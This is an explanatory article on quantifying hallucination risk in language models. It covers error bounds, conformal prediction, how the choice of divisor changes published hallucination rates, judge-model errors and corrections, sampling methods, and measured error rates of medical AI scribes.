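# Quantifying the risk of hallucination: rates, probabilistic bounds and deployment decisions

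## What hallucination risk means and what a bound promises

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines them as plausible falsehoods. Their plausibility is a large part of the problem, because a wrong date in a well-formed sentence is harder to notice than a garbled sentence. A hospital or law firm that wants to use a model therefore needs to know how often it will hallucinate on the organization's own questions and how much damage will follow. Testing can partly answer this by providing a bound, a number that the true error rate stays below under stated assumptions.

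### Two kinds of hallucination

Evaluators have to choose what to check a statement against before they can call it false. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) have the evaluator first fix a reference, which may be a source document, a database or the real world, and a rule for which source to follow when two disagree. The evaluator then breaks the output into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own, and marks each as true, false or unknown. One false claim makes the output a hallucination. Research on automatic summaries has long used a stricter convention, which counts any statement the source does not support, even a true one. A working definition that covers both conventions is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source material.

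Liu and colleagues give an example of a model contradicting material that the user supplied. A news article reports that a company had quarterly revenue of 2.1 billion dollars, short of the 2.3 billion that analysts expected. The model's summary gives the right revenue but adds that the company exceeded expectations. Anyone with the article can catch the error. In their example of a model contradicting facts about the world, the user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. The user has supplied no document, so a checker has to find an outside source, which can be slow or impossible for obscure questions.

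Many papers call these two kinds "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but "extrinsic" has no settled meaning. Kalai and colleagues apply it to outputs that contradict the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the training data alone and treats factual accuracy separately. By that definition, if a model trained on data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but not hallucinating, even though Paris hosted the 2024 Games. This distinction helps developers, because the two faults need different repairs, but it is less useful for estimating risk. An outdated drug dose can injure a patient whether or not the training data once supported it.

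Citations produce the hardest borderline cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) consider a response that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement was true when they wrote, but *Miranda*, a real case about police questioning, does not support it. They count the response as a hallucination because it falsely claims that a source supports the statement. Without the citation, they would call it incomplete. A response citing an invented case would be a hallucination for the same reason. Some vendors have used a narrower definition. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve the word for cases, statutes and regulations that do not exist. By that standard, Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer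 would be free of hallucinations.

What counts as a hallucination can change the measured rate several times over. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked each model to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses, but got the journal, year and listed authors all right in only 19.9%. Across the models, when a reference named a real paper but got details wrong, the usual fault was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore failed about a quarter or about four-fifths of the time, depending on whether an invented co-author counts.

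### Two sources of chance

A model may give different answers to the same question. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. Output can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the token chosen. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the variation in two small, older models by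 repeating identical prompts at temperature zero. It found distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for llama3.1-8b.

Many of those differences are only in wording, but others change the facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

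Chance also enters through the questions. Users send some that the model handles reliably and some that it does not, and nobody knows in advance which will come next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with a standard identity from statistics. Let $H$ be 1 if an answer contains a hallucination and 0 if it does not, and let $p(x)$ be the probability of a hallucination on question $x$. Then

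$$\operatorname{Var}(H) = \operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)] + \operatorname{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))].$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)]$, which Wang calls data noise, measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The remaining term, prediction noise, measures how much answers to the same question vary.

The split between prediction noise and data noise matters because it determines whether asking a question again can expose a false answer. Suppose two systems both hallucinate in 10% of answers. System A has a 10% chance of error on every question, so all of its variance is prediction noise. System B is always wrong on one question in ten and always right on the rest, so all of its variance is data noise. Asking again is a decent check on system A, since a second answer will usually differ from a false first one, but it doesn't help with system B, which repeats the same falsehood every time.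 Similarly, testing a system repeatedly on one fixed set of questions reveals only prediction noise, as Wang warns, and doesn't show how the score would change with a different set of equally good questions.

### Probability, severity and expected harm

The probability of a hallucination is the chance that an output contains one, taken over both the questions asked and the answers the model might give. It depends on the questions as well as the model, so the same model can have a low probability in one office and a high one in another.

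Severity is how much harm a hallucination does if someone acts on it. A wrong publication year in a reading list wastes a few minutes, while a wrong drug dose can kill a patient.

Expected harm is the probability that a hallucination occurs, goes unnoticed and leads someone to act, multiplied by the harm that results. If 1% of answers contain a hallucination, readers catch nine in ten of these and act on the rest, and each one they act on costs $500, the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × $500, or 50 cents per answer. A system that hallucinates in only 0.1% of answers has the same expected harm if its readers catch none of the hallucinations and act on them all.

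### Retrieval and abstention

Developers have two common ways to lower the probability without changing the model. One is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and places the relevant ones in the prompt beside the user's question. Magesh and colleagues compare it to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model with retrieval can read the date from the case record instead of relying on what it learned in training. Retrieval may still fail if the search returns the wrong document or the model misreads the right one. When Magesh and colleagues asked the legal tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it described a real case and attributed it to him.

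The other is abstention, in which the system declines to answer or passes the question to a person. Bang and colleagues observe that abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding knowledge, whereas retrieval adds knowledge. Abstention also lowers the answered share, the fraction of questions on which the system does not abstain. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, with invented references in 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. It invented references in 21.3% of the responses in which it did answer. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless. Models often guess when they could abstain, in large part because of how developers train and grade them.

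### What an upper bound means

A tester who checks 300 answers and finds no hallucinations can report, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of about 1% on the hallucination rate, but cannot conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 answers would find no hallucinations about one time in 20, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05.

The 95% describes the method. If many testers repeated the whole exercise, each with a fresh random sample of questions and answers, at least 95% of them would compute a bound above the true rate. The rest would compute one that is too low, and they couldn't tell this from their results. Saying that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below this particular number is a different claim, which requires an assumption about which rates were likely before the test. The 95% is the confidence in the bound, not the share of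 answers that are correct. In the example, the bound limits errors to about 1% of answers.

The bound also depends on the conditions of the test. It applies to the average hallucination rate on questions like those in the sample, answered by the version of the system that the tester ran. A judge (a person or another model) labels the answers, and the judge's mistakes affect the count. The bound does not limit the risk that any particular answer is wrong. It also does not measure severity, so the rare errors of a system with a 1% bound could be trivial or lethal.

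### Calibration sets and exchangeability

Developers use labelled examples to grade a finished system, and also to decide in advance when it should abstain. For the second purpose, they collect questions with known correct answers, called a calibration set, and look at which confidence scores the system gives when it makes errors. They then choose a score below which the system will not answer. Developers keep the calibration set out of training because a model may do far better on examples it has already seen than on new ones.

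Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns this practice into a guarantee by ranking scores. Suppose that each of 99 calibration examples receives a score, with higher scores for worse errors. If nothing sets a new case apart from these 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being the worst. A developer who sets the limit at the worst calibration score can therefore expect a new case to exceed it at most 1% of the time. The argument needs no assumption about how good the model is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that the guarantee holds even if the score is uninformative, but the limit is then too loose to be useful.

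The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that nothing sets the new case apart from the tested ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, informally describe an exchangeable sequence as "equally likely to appear in any order". Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, and so is a random sample drawn without replacement from a fixed pool. Suppose a hospital draws 1,000 questions at random from last year's log, labels them, and applies the resulting threshold to the rest of that log. The assumption holds because chance alone decided which questions were labelled. It may fail if the hospital applies the same threshold to next year's questions, after new drugs have come onto the market or patients have started using a system that only doctors used before. Such a difference between tested and actual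 cases is called distribution shift.

### Averages and particular cases

Even with exchangeable data, the usual guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases. Suppose that of every 10,000 questions a medical system answers, 200 concern rare diseases, and the system gets 80 of those wrong along with 20 of the other 9,800. Its overall error rate is 1%, so it satisfies a marginal guarantee of at most 1%. But that guarantee is close to meaningless for a patient with a rare disease, because the system gets 40% of rare-disease questions wrong.

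A conditional guarantee would hold for a particular question, user group or context. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that, without further assumptions, no method can provide one for every possible input. A developer can obtain guarantees for a few groups named in advance if each group has its own labelled examples. Those examples are scarcest where the guarantee matters most. In a random calibration set of 1,000 questions from the hospital above, only about 20 would concern rare diseases.

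A marginal guarantee averages over the calibration set as well as over the new question and its answer, as *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) explains. A hospital has only one calibration set, and its success rate with that set can be somewhat above or below the target. For a target of 90% and 1,000 calibration examples, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%. That range is tolerable for many purposes, and larger calibration sets narrow it.

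The gap between groups is more dangerous because the average depends on what share of the questions comes from each group. If a genetics clinic adopts the hospital's system and half of its questions concern rare diseases, the overall error rate rises to about 20%, even though the model hasn't changed. A deployer with a low error rate therefore still has three questions to settle. How large is the risk in the domain where people will use the system? Can anyone bound it there, and does the bound cover each group of users or only their average? Given the answers, which uses should the deployer allow, restrict or refuse?

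## How a hallucination rate is defined and measured

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of chances for one to occur. Testers count those chances in different ways, so the same set of answers can yield very different rates.

### The choice of divisor

Suppose a pharmacy tests a chatbot on 100 questions. The chatbot declines 20 and answers 80, with five checkable claims in each answer. A pharmacist finds 16 false claims, spread over 12 answers, and the other 68 answers are entirely right.

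| Divisor | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 16 / 400 | 4% |
| Questions asked | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Questions answered | 12 / 80 | 15% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 12 / 32 | 37.5% |

A rate "per response" could be either 12% or 15%, depending on whether the tester counts "I don't know" as a response.

All of these rates are correct, but they are useful to different people. An editor who checks every statement needs the rate per claim. The pharmacy's manager needs the rate per question asked, because it predicts how many false answers the chatbot will give in a month. A customer who has just received an answer cares about the rate per question answered. The 37.5% is mainly useful to developers, since it shows how often the chatbot gives a false answer when it can't give a right one.

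Converting a rate per claim into a rate per answer requires knowing how the false claims are distributed across answers. If answers contain ten claims each and 3% of claims are false, the share of answers containing a falsehood can range from 3%, if the false claims fill a few answers completely, to 30%, if no answer has more than one. If each claim failed independently, the share would be 26%. Long documents can therefore often contain a falsehood even when nearly every sentence is true. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores by the document in its version of a legal benchmark from the software company Harvey. It gives no credit to a piece of work with any material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

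### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall whose published hallucination rate uses the least familiar of these divisors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. Software built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number. The tested model gets no documents or search tools, and the testers tell it that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly.

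A grading model then compares each answer with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

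$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. The company dropped the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected errors. Most models scored lower as a result, although the models had not changed.

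As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" effort setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 12 = 67) and gave partial answers or abstained on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate by the formula above is therefore 12/21, or about 57%, though the published scores are rounded, so the exact figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Yet only about 13% of its answers were wrong, or 12% if the remaining 9% were all partial answers.

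Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had one of the two lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. In the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) described it as "the least likely to hallucinate", without mentioning the divisor. Carbon was outside the top three on net score, where third place scored 64, so it can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. It gives fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2 but also fewer right ones, so comparing only the 4% and 57% rates could mislead a reader about which model is the better source of facts.

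The same divisor has caused confusion before. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* correctly described this as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a deeplearning.ai article, mistakenly presented the 88% as a share of all answers, although it also gave an accuracy of 54% and the two shares would add up to 142%.

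### How the divisor changes the ranking

The launch results for AA-Omniscience show how much a ranking can depend on the divisor. In the table below, the accuracy and hallucination rates come from Jackson and colleagues and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other two columns are calculated from these rates and exclude partial answers from the count of questions answered.

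| Model | Correct, of questions asked | Wrong, of questions asked | Wrong, of questions answered | Published hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |

Haiku had by far the lowest published rate of the three, but its answers were more likely to be wrong than Opus's. Its rate was low because it declined most questions, and when it answered, it was wrong more often than right. Very small models can rank well for the same reason. LFM3-1.7B, with about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current list, at 8%. If a model with that rate answered only 5 of 100 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 8% of the other 95, about 60% of its answers would be wrong.

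The published rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9% of questions on which it now abstains or is only partly right, and changed in no other way. Its accuracy would rise to 88% with no new errors, but its hallucination rate would jump from 57% to 100%, because all its remaining failures would be wrong answers. The rate therefore describes how a model behaves on questions it can't answer correctly. To predict the number of false answers, a deployer also needs to know how common those questions are.

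Two successive models tested on the earlier question set show this trade-off. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% against 63.6%. In every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, so their net scores were level. Anthropic describes a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

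The net score avoids the problem with the divisor, but it counts a wrong answer as doing exactly as much harm as a right answer does good. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might halve the penalty, whereas a hospital might want to raise it. If Gemini 4 Carbon answered 60% of questions correctly, a 4% hallucination rate would mean it answered 1.6% of them wrongly. Its net score would be about 58, well below Fable's 67. If each wrong answer subtracted two points instead of one, the order would reverse, with Carbon at about 57 and Fable at 55.

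Refusals complicate these scores further. When a request triggers safety filters, Anthropic's Fable models sometimes pass it to an older model, so the resulting scores describe a mixture of two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of its tests of Fable 5, mostly on science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut Fable 5's score from 93% to 56%. A deployer should test the same setup its users will get.

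### Results by domain

No model led in every domain when AA-Omniscience launched. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the names are of little use now. For buyers, a model's overall rank may be a poor guide to its rank in their own field.

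For current models, Artificial Analysis presents domain scores as a colour chart, with green for the best score in each domain and red for the worst. This helps a hospital choose between models, but the best-scoring model in health could still be wrong too often for the hospital. The chart also can't show whether models do better in health than in law, because the colours are relative to each domain. Narrower topics have about 71 questions on average, which is too few to measure rare errors.

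AA-Omniscience also tests only a model's memory. In its FACTS benchmarks, Google DeepMind (2025) scores memory separately from how well a model searches, uses a supplied document and reads images. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test. A law firm whose tool searches case records therefore can't use a memory test to infer the tool's error rate, or even how much an upgrade will reduce it.

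### One correct answer or consistent correctness

Testers must also decide how many times to ask each question. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the set from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Their failure rate rose from 2–4% to an average of 14%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

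The gap between the two measures depends on how errors are spread over questions. If a model answers question $x$ correctly with probability $r(x)$, its single-try accuracy is the average of $r(x)$, and its chance of being right on all of $k$ independent tries is the average of $r(x)^k$. The two systems compared earlier both have a 10% error rate. System A, whose errors fall at random, would get five tries in a row right only 59% of the time, while system B, which always fails the same questions, would still score 90%. By comparison, a model with a 3% chance of error on every try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. Variants of a question also make the test harder, because a model may answer one wording correctly every time and fail on another.

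A model's average score can be stable across runs even if its individual answers are not. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on several models and found that the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably before multiplication by 100. They reasonably concluded that one run was enough to score a model. But with 6,000 questions, the standard deviation would be only 0.005 even if 900 answers were equally likely to be right or wrong on each run and the rest never changed, because changes in one direction mostly cancel changes in the other.

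Which measure to use depends on the job. The single-try rate predicts the number of false answers, since each user normally asks once. Consistency matters more to a bank that explains the same overdraft fees to thousands of customers and wants to know whether any of them will get a false explanation. The 14% is not the chance that a user receives a wrong answer. *Humanity's First Exam* also counts mistakes of every kind, and 73% of them came from misreading images, so its results don't transfer directly to a text-only chatbot.

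### Errors by the judge

All of these rates assume that someone has labelled the answers correctly. People are slow and expensive, so testers usually give the work to another model. Such a judge can make two kinds of mistake, passing a hallucination or flagging a sound answer. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of hallucinations that it flags, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of sound answers that it passes. If the true hallucination rate is $p$, the judge flags a share $p \cdot Se$ of all answers rightly and a share $(1-p)(1-Sp)$ wrongly. The observed rate $q$ is therefore

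$$q = p\cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp).$$

If 100 of 10,000 answers contain a hallucination, a judge with perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity flags all 100, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound answers, or 495 more. The observed rate is then 5.95%, about six times the true rate of 1%, and about five in six flags are false alarms. A judge that is right about 95% of the time can therefore be nearly useless for measuring a hallucination rate of 1%.

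A judge's errors can also understate the hallucination rate when the true rate is high. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity overstates any true rate below 20% and understates any above it. A true rate of 1% is measured as 5.75%, and a true rate of 50% as 42.5%. This makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can undo the distortion by solving for $p$:

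$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example it gives (0.0595 − 0.05)/0.95, which is the true 1%. But when hallucinations are rare, a small error in the specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the tester believed the specificity was 96%, the corrected rate would be 2%, and at 94% it would be slightly below zero. Even checking the judge on 500 sound answers leaves a standard error of about one percentage point in the specificity. The tester must also have measured sensitivity and specificity on similar material, since a judge that works well on news summaries may miss errors in drug interactions.

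These judges are widely used, but evidence of their accuracy is limited. For the original AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did, but they gave no error rate. Its task was relatively easy because it had a reference answer to compare against, whereas a judge of summaries has to find unsupported statements without one. In *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues (2025) had people label summaries on which popular automatic detectors had disagreed, and found that even the best detectors were right only about half the time. Because these cases were chosen to be hard and the detectors included models as old as GPT-4o, the result doesn't show how accurate a current judge is on typical text. It does suggest that agreement with human graders on easy cases is weak evidence of accuracy on subtle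 ones.

Some errors come from the grading rules rather than the judge. In the original instructions for AA-Omniscience, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28. In many similar cases, a careful grader could defend either grade. Small disagreements can change the published hallucination rate substantially because its divisor is small. If the grader moved three of Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers per 100 questions from "incorrect" to "partially correct", its rate would fall from 57% to 43%.

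Using several judges can reduce errors specific to one judge, such as a preference for answers from its own model family, but not errors that all the judges share. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges for some of its tests but a single one, now GPT-5.6 Luna, for AA-Omniscience.

### Combining machine and human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, uses a few human labels to correct many machine labels. A model judges all the answers in a large sample, and people also label a smaller random sample from the same pool. The estimate is the judge's rate on the large sample, plus the average difference between human and machine labels on the small one:

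$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(y_k - f_k).$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the judge flags an answer and $y$ is 1 if a person finds a hallucination in it. Suppose the judge flags 6% of 10,000 answers. People also check a further 500 answers and find hallucinations in five, while the judge flags 30. The judge has overstated the rate by 25/500, or five percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 1%. The tester doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, or even to have a good judge, because the human sample measures the judge's bias directly. The method does require that the human labels are correct and that the answers people check are a random sample.

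A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. In this example the standard error is about one percentage point, compared with 0.44 points for the 500 human labels alone, because the judge disagrees with people on 5% of answers and this adds more noise than the 10,000 machine labels remove. As a rough rule, the basic method helps only if the judge makes mistakes less often than the system hallucinates. With a judge that disagreed with people on 0.3% of answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.27 points. A later refinement gives poor machine labels less weight, so that with enough data they do not make the estimate less precise. With the judge in this example, it would reduce the variance by about 15% compared with human labels alone. For systems with very low hallucination rates, an automatic judge therefore saves less human work than one might hope.

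Testers can often get a better estimate by using the judge's flags to choose which answers people check. They might check 200 of the 600 flagged answers and 300 of the 9,400 that the judge passed. If 33 of the 200 flagged answers contain hallucinations and none of the 300 passed answers do, the estimate is 0.06 × 33/200, again about 1%. Checking only flagged answers would be a mistake, because testers couldn't tell how many hallucinations the judge misses. Even if people find no hallucinations in the 300 passed answers, the rate among all 9,400 passed answers could still be as high as about 1%, which would roughly double the overall rate.

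### Drawing a test sample for a domain

A precise estimate is of little use if the test questions differ from those users ask. The best source is a log of real queries, from a pilot of the system or, before one exists, from a help desk or search box that serves the same people. The tester should draw from the log at random and keep repeated questions in proportion to their frequency, since a false answer to a common question reaches more people. Questions often make sense only in context, so it is better to sample whole conversations. Questions from one conversation also tend to resemble each other, so ten questions from one user provide less information than ten from different users.

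Simple random sampling leaves few examples of rare but important questions, like the 2% that concern rare diseases in the earlier hospital example. The tester can instead divide the log into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. If stratum $h$ accounts for a share $W_h$ of real queries and has an estimated hallucination rate $\hat p_h$, the overall estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h.$$

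Suppose the hospital tests 300 rare-disease questions and 700 others. As before, the true error rates are 40% and 0.2%, so the tester should find about 120 errors among the rare-disease questions and one or two among the rest. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the hospital's questions gives an overall rate of 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 1%. Dividing all the errors by 1,000 would give 12%, which is too high because rare-disease questions make up 30% of the test but only 2% of the hospital's questions. The tester also gets a much more precise estimate for rare diseases than from a simple random sample of the same size, and can recompute the overall rate for a clinic with a different mix of questions.

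Stress tests do not estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because they use questions chosen for their difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* began with questions that models had failed, and AA-Omniscience excludes those that most models find easy. Fable 5.2's 12% rate of wrong answers therefore does not predict its rate in any particular workplace. The rate could be lower at a firm whose staff ask routine questions, or higher at one whose staff ask about obscure local regulations. AA-Omniscience is also entirely in English, and Jackson and colleagues warn that its heavy use of American and British sources may limit what it shows about other countries.

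A stress test can still help estimate the hallucination rate in real use if the tester knows how often the difficult cases occur there. Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer to 30% of questions that rest on a mistaken premise, such as a request for the dose of a drug that does not exist. If 2% of real queries contain such a premise, false answers to them add 0.6 percentage points to the rate per question asked. This calculation holds only if the invented questions are about as hard as the real ones, so the tester should take as many test questions as possible from the log of real queries.

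## Measured rates in medicine, law, software and research

Researchers have measured hallucination rates on real or realistic work in several professions, and the results vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some systems hallucinate less than others, but much of the variation comes from what researchers counted and how strictly they judged it.

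### Medical notes and record summaries

The most detailed measurements concern AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft a clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked notes that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used other AI models to look for errors in notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated notes from their own clinics during a two-month pilot in 2024.

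Bodanki and colleagues tested a different kind of tool across seven hospitals. It is part of Epic's record software and summarizes a patient's existing hospital record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their results.

| Study | Sample | Judge | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences in 450 notes | Two doctors per sentence; a senior clinician settled disagreements | 1.47% of sentences had a hallucination | 1.3–1.7% |
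| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes | AI models; two doctors checked samples | 31.3% of notes had a verified error of any kind | 27.0–35.6% |
| Taylor | 356 notes | The doctor who saw the patient | 11.5% of notes had a hallucination | 8.6–15.3% |
| Bodanki and colleagues, in Yesil Science | 40,452 small units of content in 671 summaries | An automated detector | 11.79% of units had a hallucination | 11.5–12.1% |

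Fox and colleagues calculated their own interval. The other three intervals were calculated from the published counts as if every sentence, note or unit were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over 18 set-ups that Asgari and colleagues built to compare prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts. In one set-up, clinicians wrote the notes as a comparison. In another, GPT-4 first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Those 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the study's total. One of the best set-ups produced three. If every set-up yielded about the same number of sentences, the rates ranged from about 0.4% to 7.5%. The average therefore depends on how many poor designs the developers tried, and a hospital should not expect it from any particular product.

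The doctors classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Omissions were more common, at 3.45% of transcript sentences, but the doctors classed only 17% of omissions as major.

Fox and colleagues designed their count to be strict. Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, 11 times for a specific kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Working separately, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then read the note and transcript, under instructions to reject a proposed error if they could defend the note at all. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings across 177 of the 565 notes.

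Some of the errors were dangerous. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from a patient with a suspected heart attack. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, when the doctor could not have examined the patient.

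By the same standard, at most 31.3% of notes contained a hallucination, because that figure also covers omissions, which made up 23% of the findings, and text in the wrong section. The products had no access to patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied the names and dates they invented. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the figure fell to 24.8%.

The standard of review matters far more than either adjustment. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and had Claude Opus 5 review the same proposed errors under a lenient instruction to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 54.8% under the strict instruction. The published interval of 27.0–35.6% reflects only the choice of consultations and does not account for how a different reviewer would have judged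 them.

Two doctors checked samples of the findings. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld all 12. But they judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine too. The strict count may therefore miss many real errors, or doctors may tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from these checks which explanation is right.

Taylor's figures come from real patients, but the doctors who judged the notes had no transcript and relied on their memory of the visit, usually from the same day. They may have missed plausible errors, which are the hardest to notice. They were also volunteers, and rated only 4.7% of the 7,545 notes in the pilot.

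Taylor also defined hallucination narrowly, as only information that nobody had discussed. The survey had a separate category for real information that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, and 9.3% of notes contained such an error. Asgari and colleagues would have called many of these errors hallucinations. Between 11.5% and 20.8% of notes had at least one of the two kinds of error, depending on how often both occurred in the same note.

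In the pilot, 337 of the 356 notes (94.7%) were free of significant errors, meaning errors whose risk of harm the doctor rated 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. About a third of the notes had some fault, and 19 (5.3%, with an interval of 3.4–8.2%) had a significant one.

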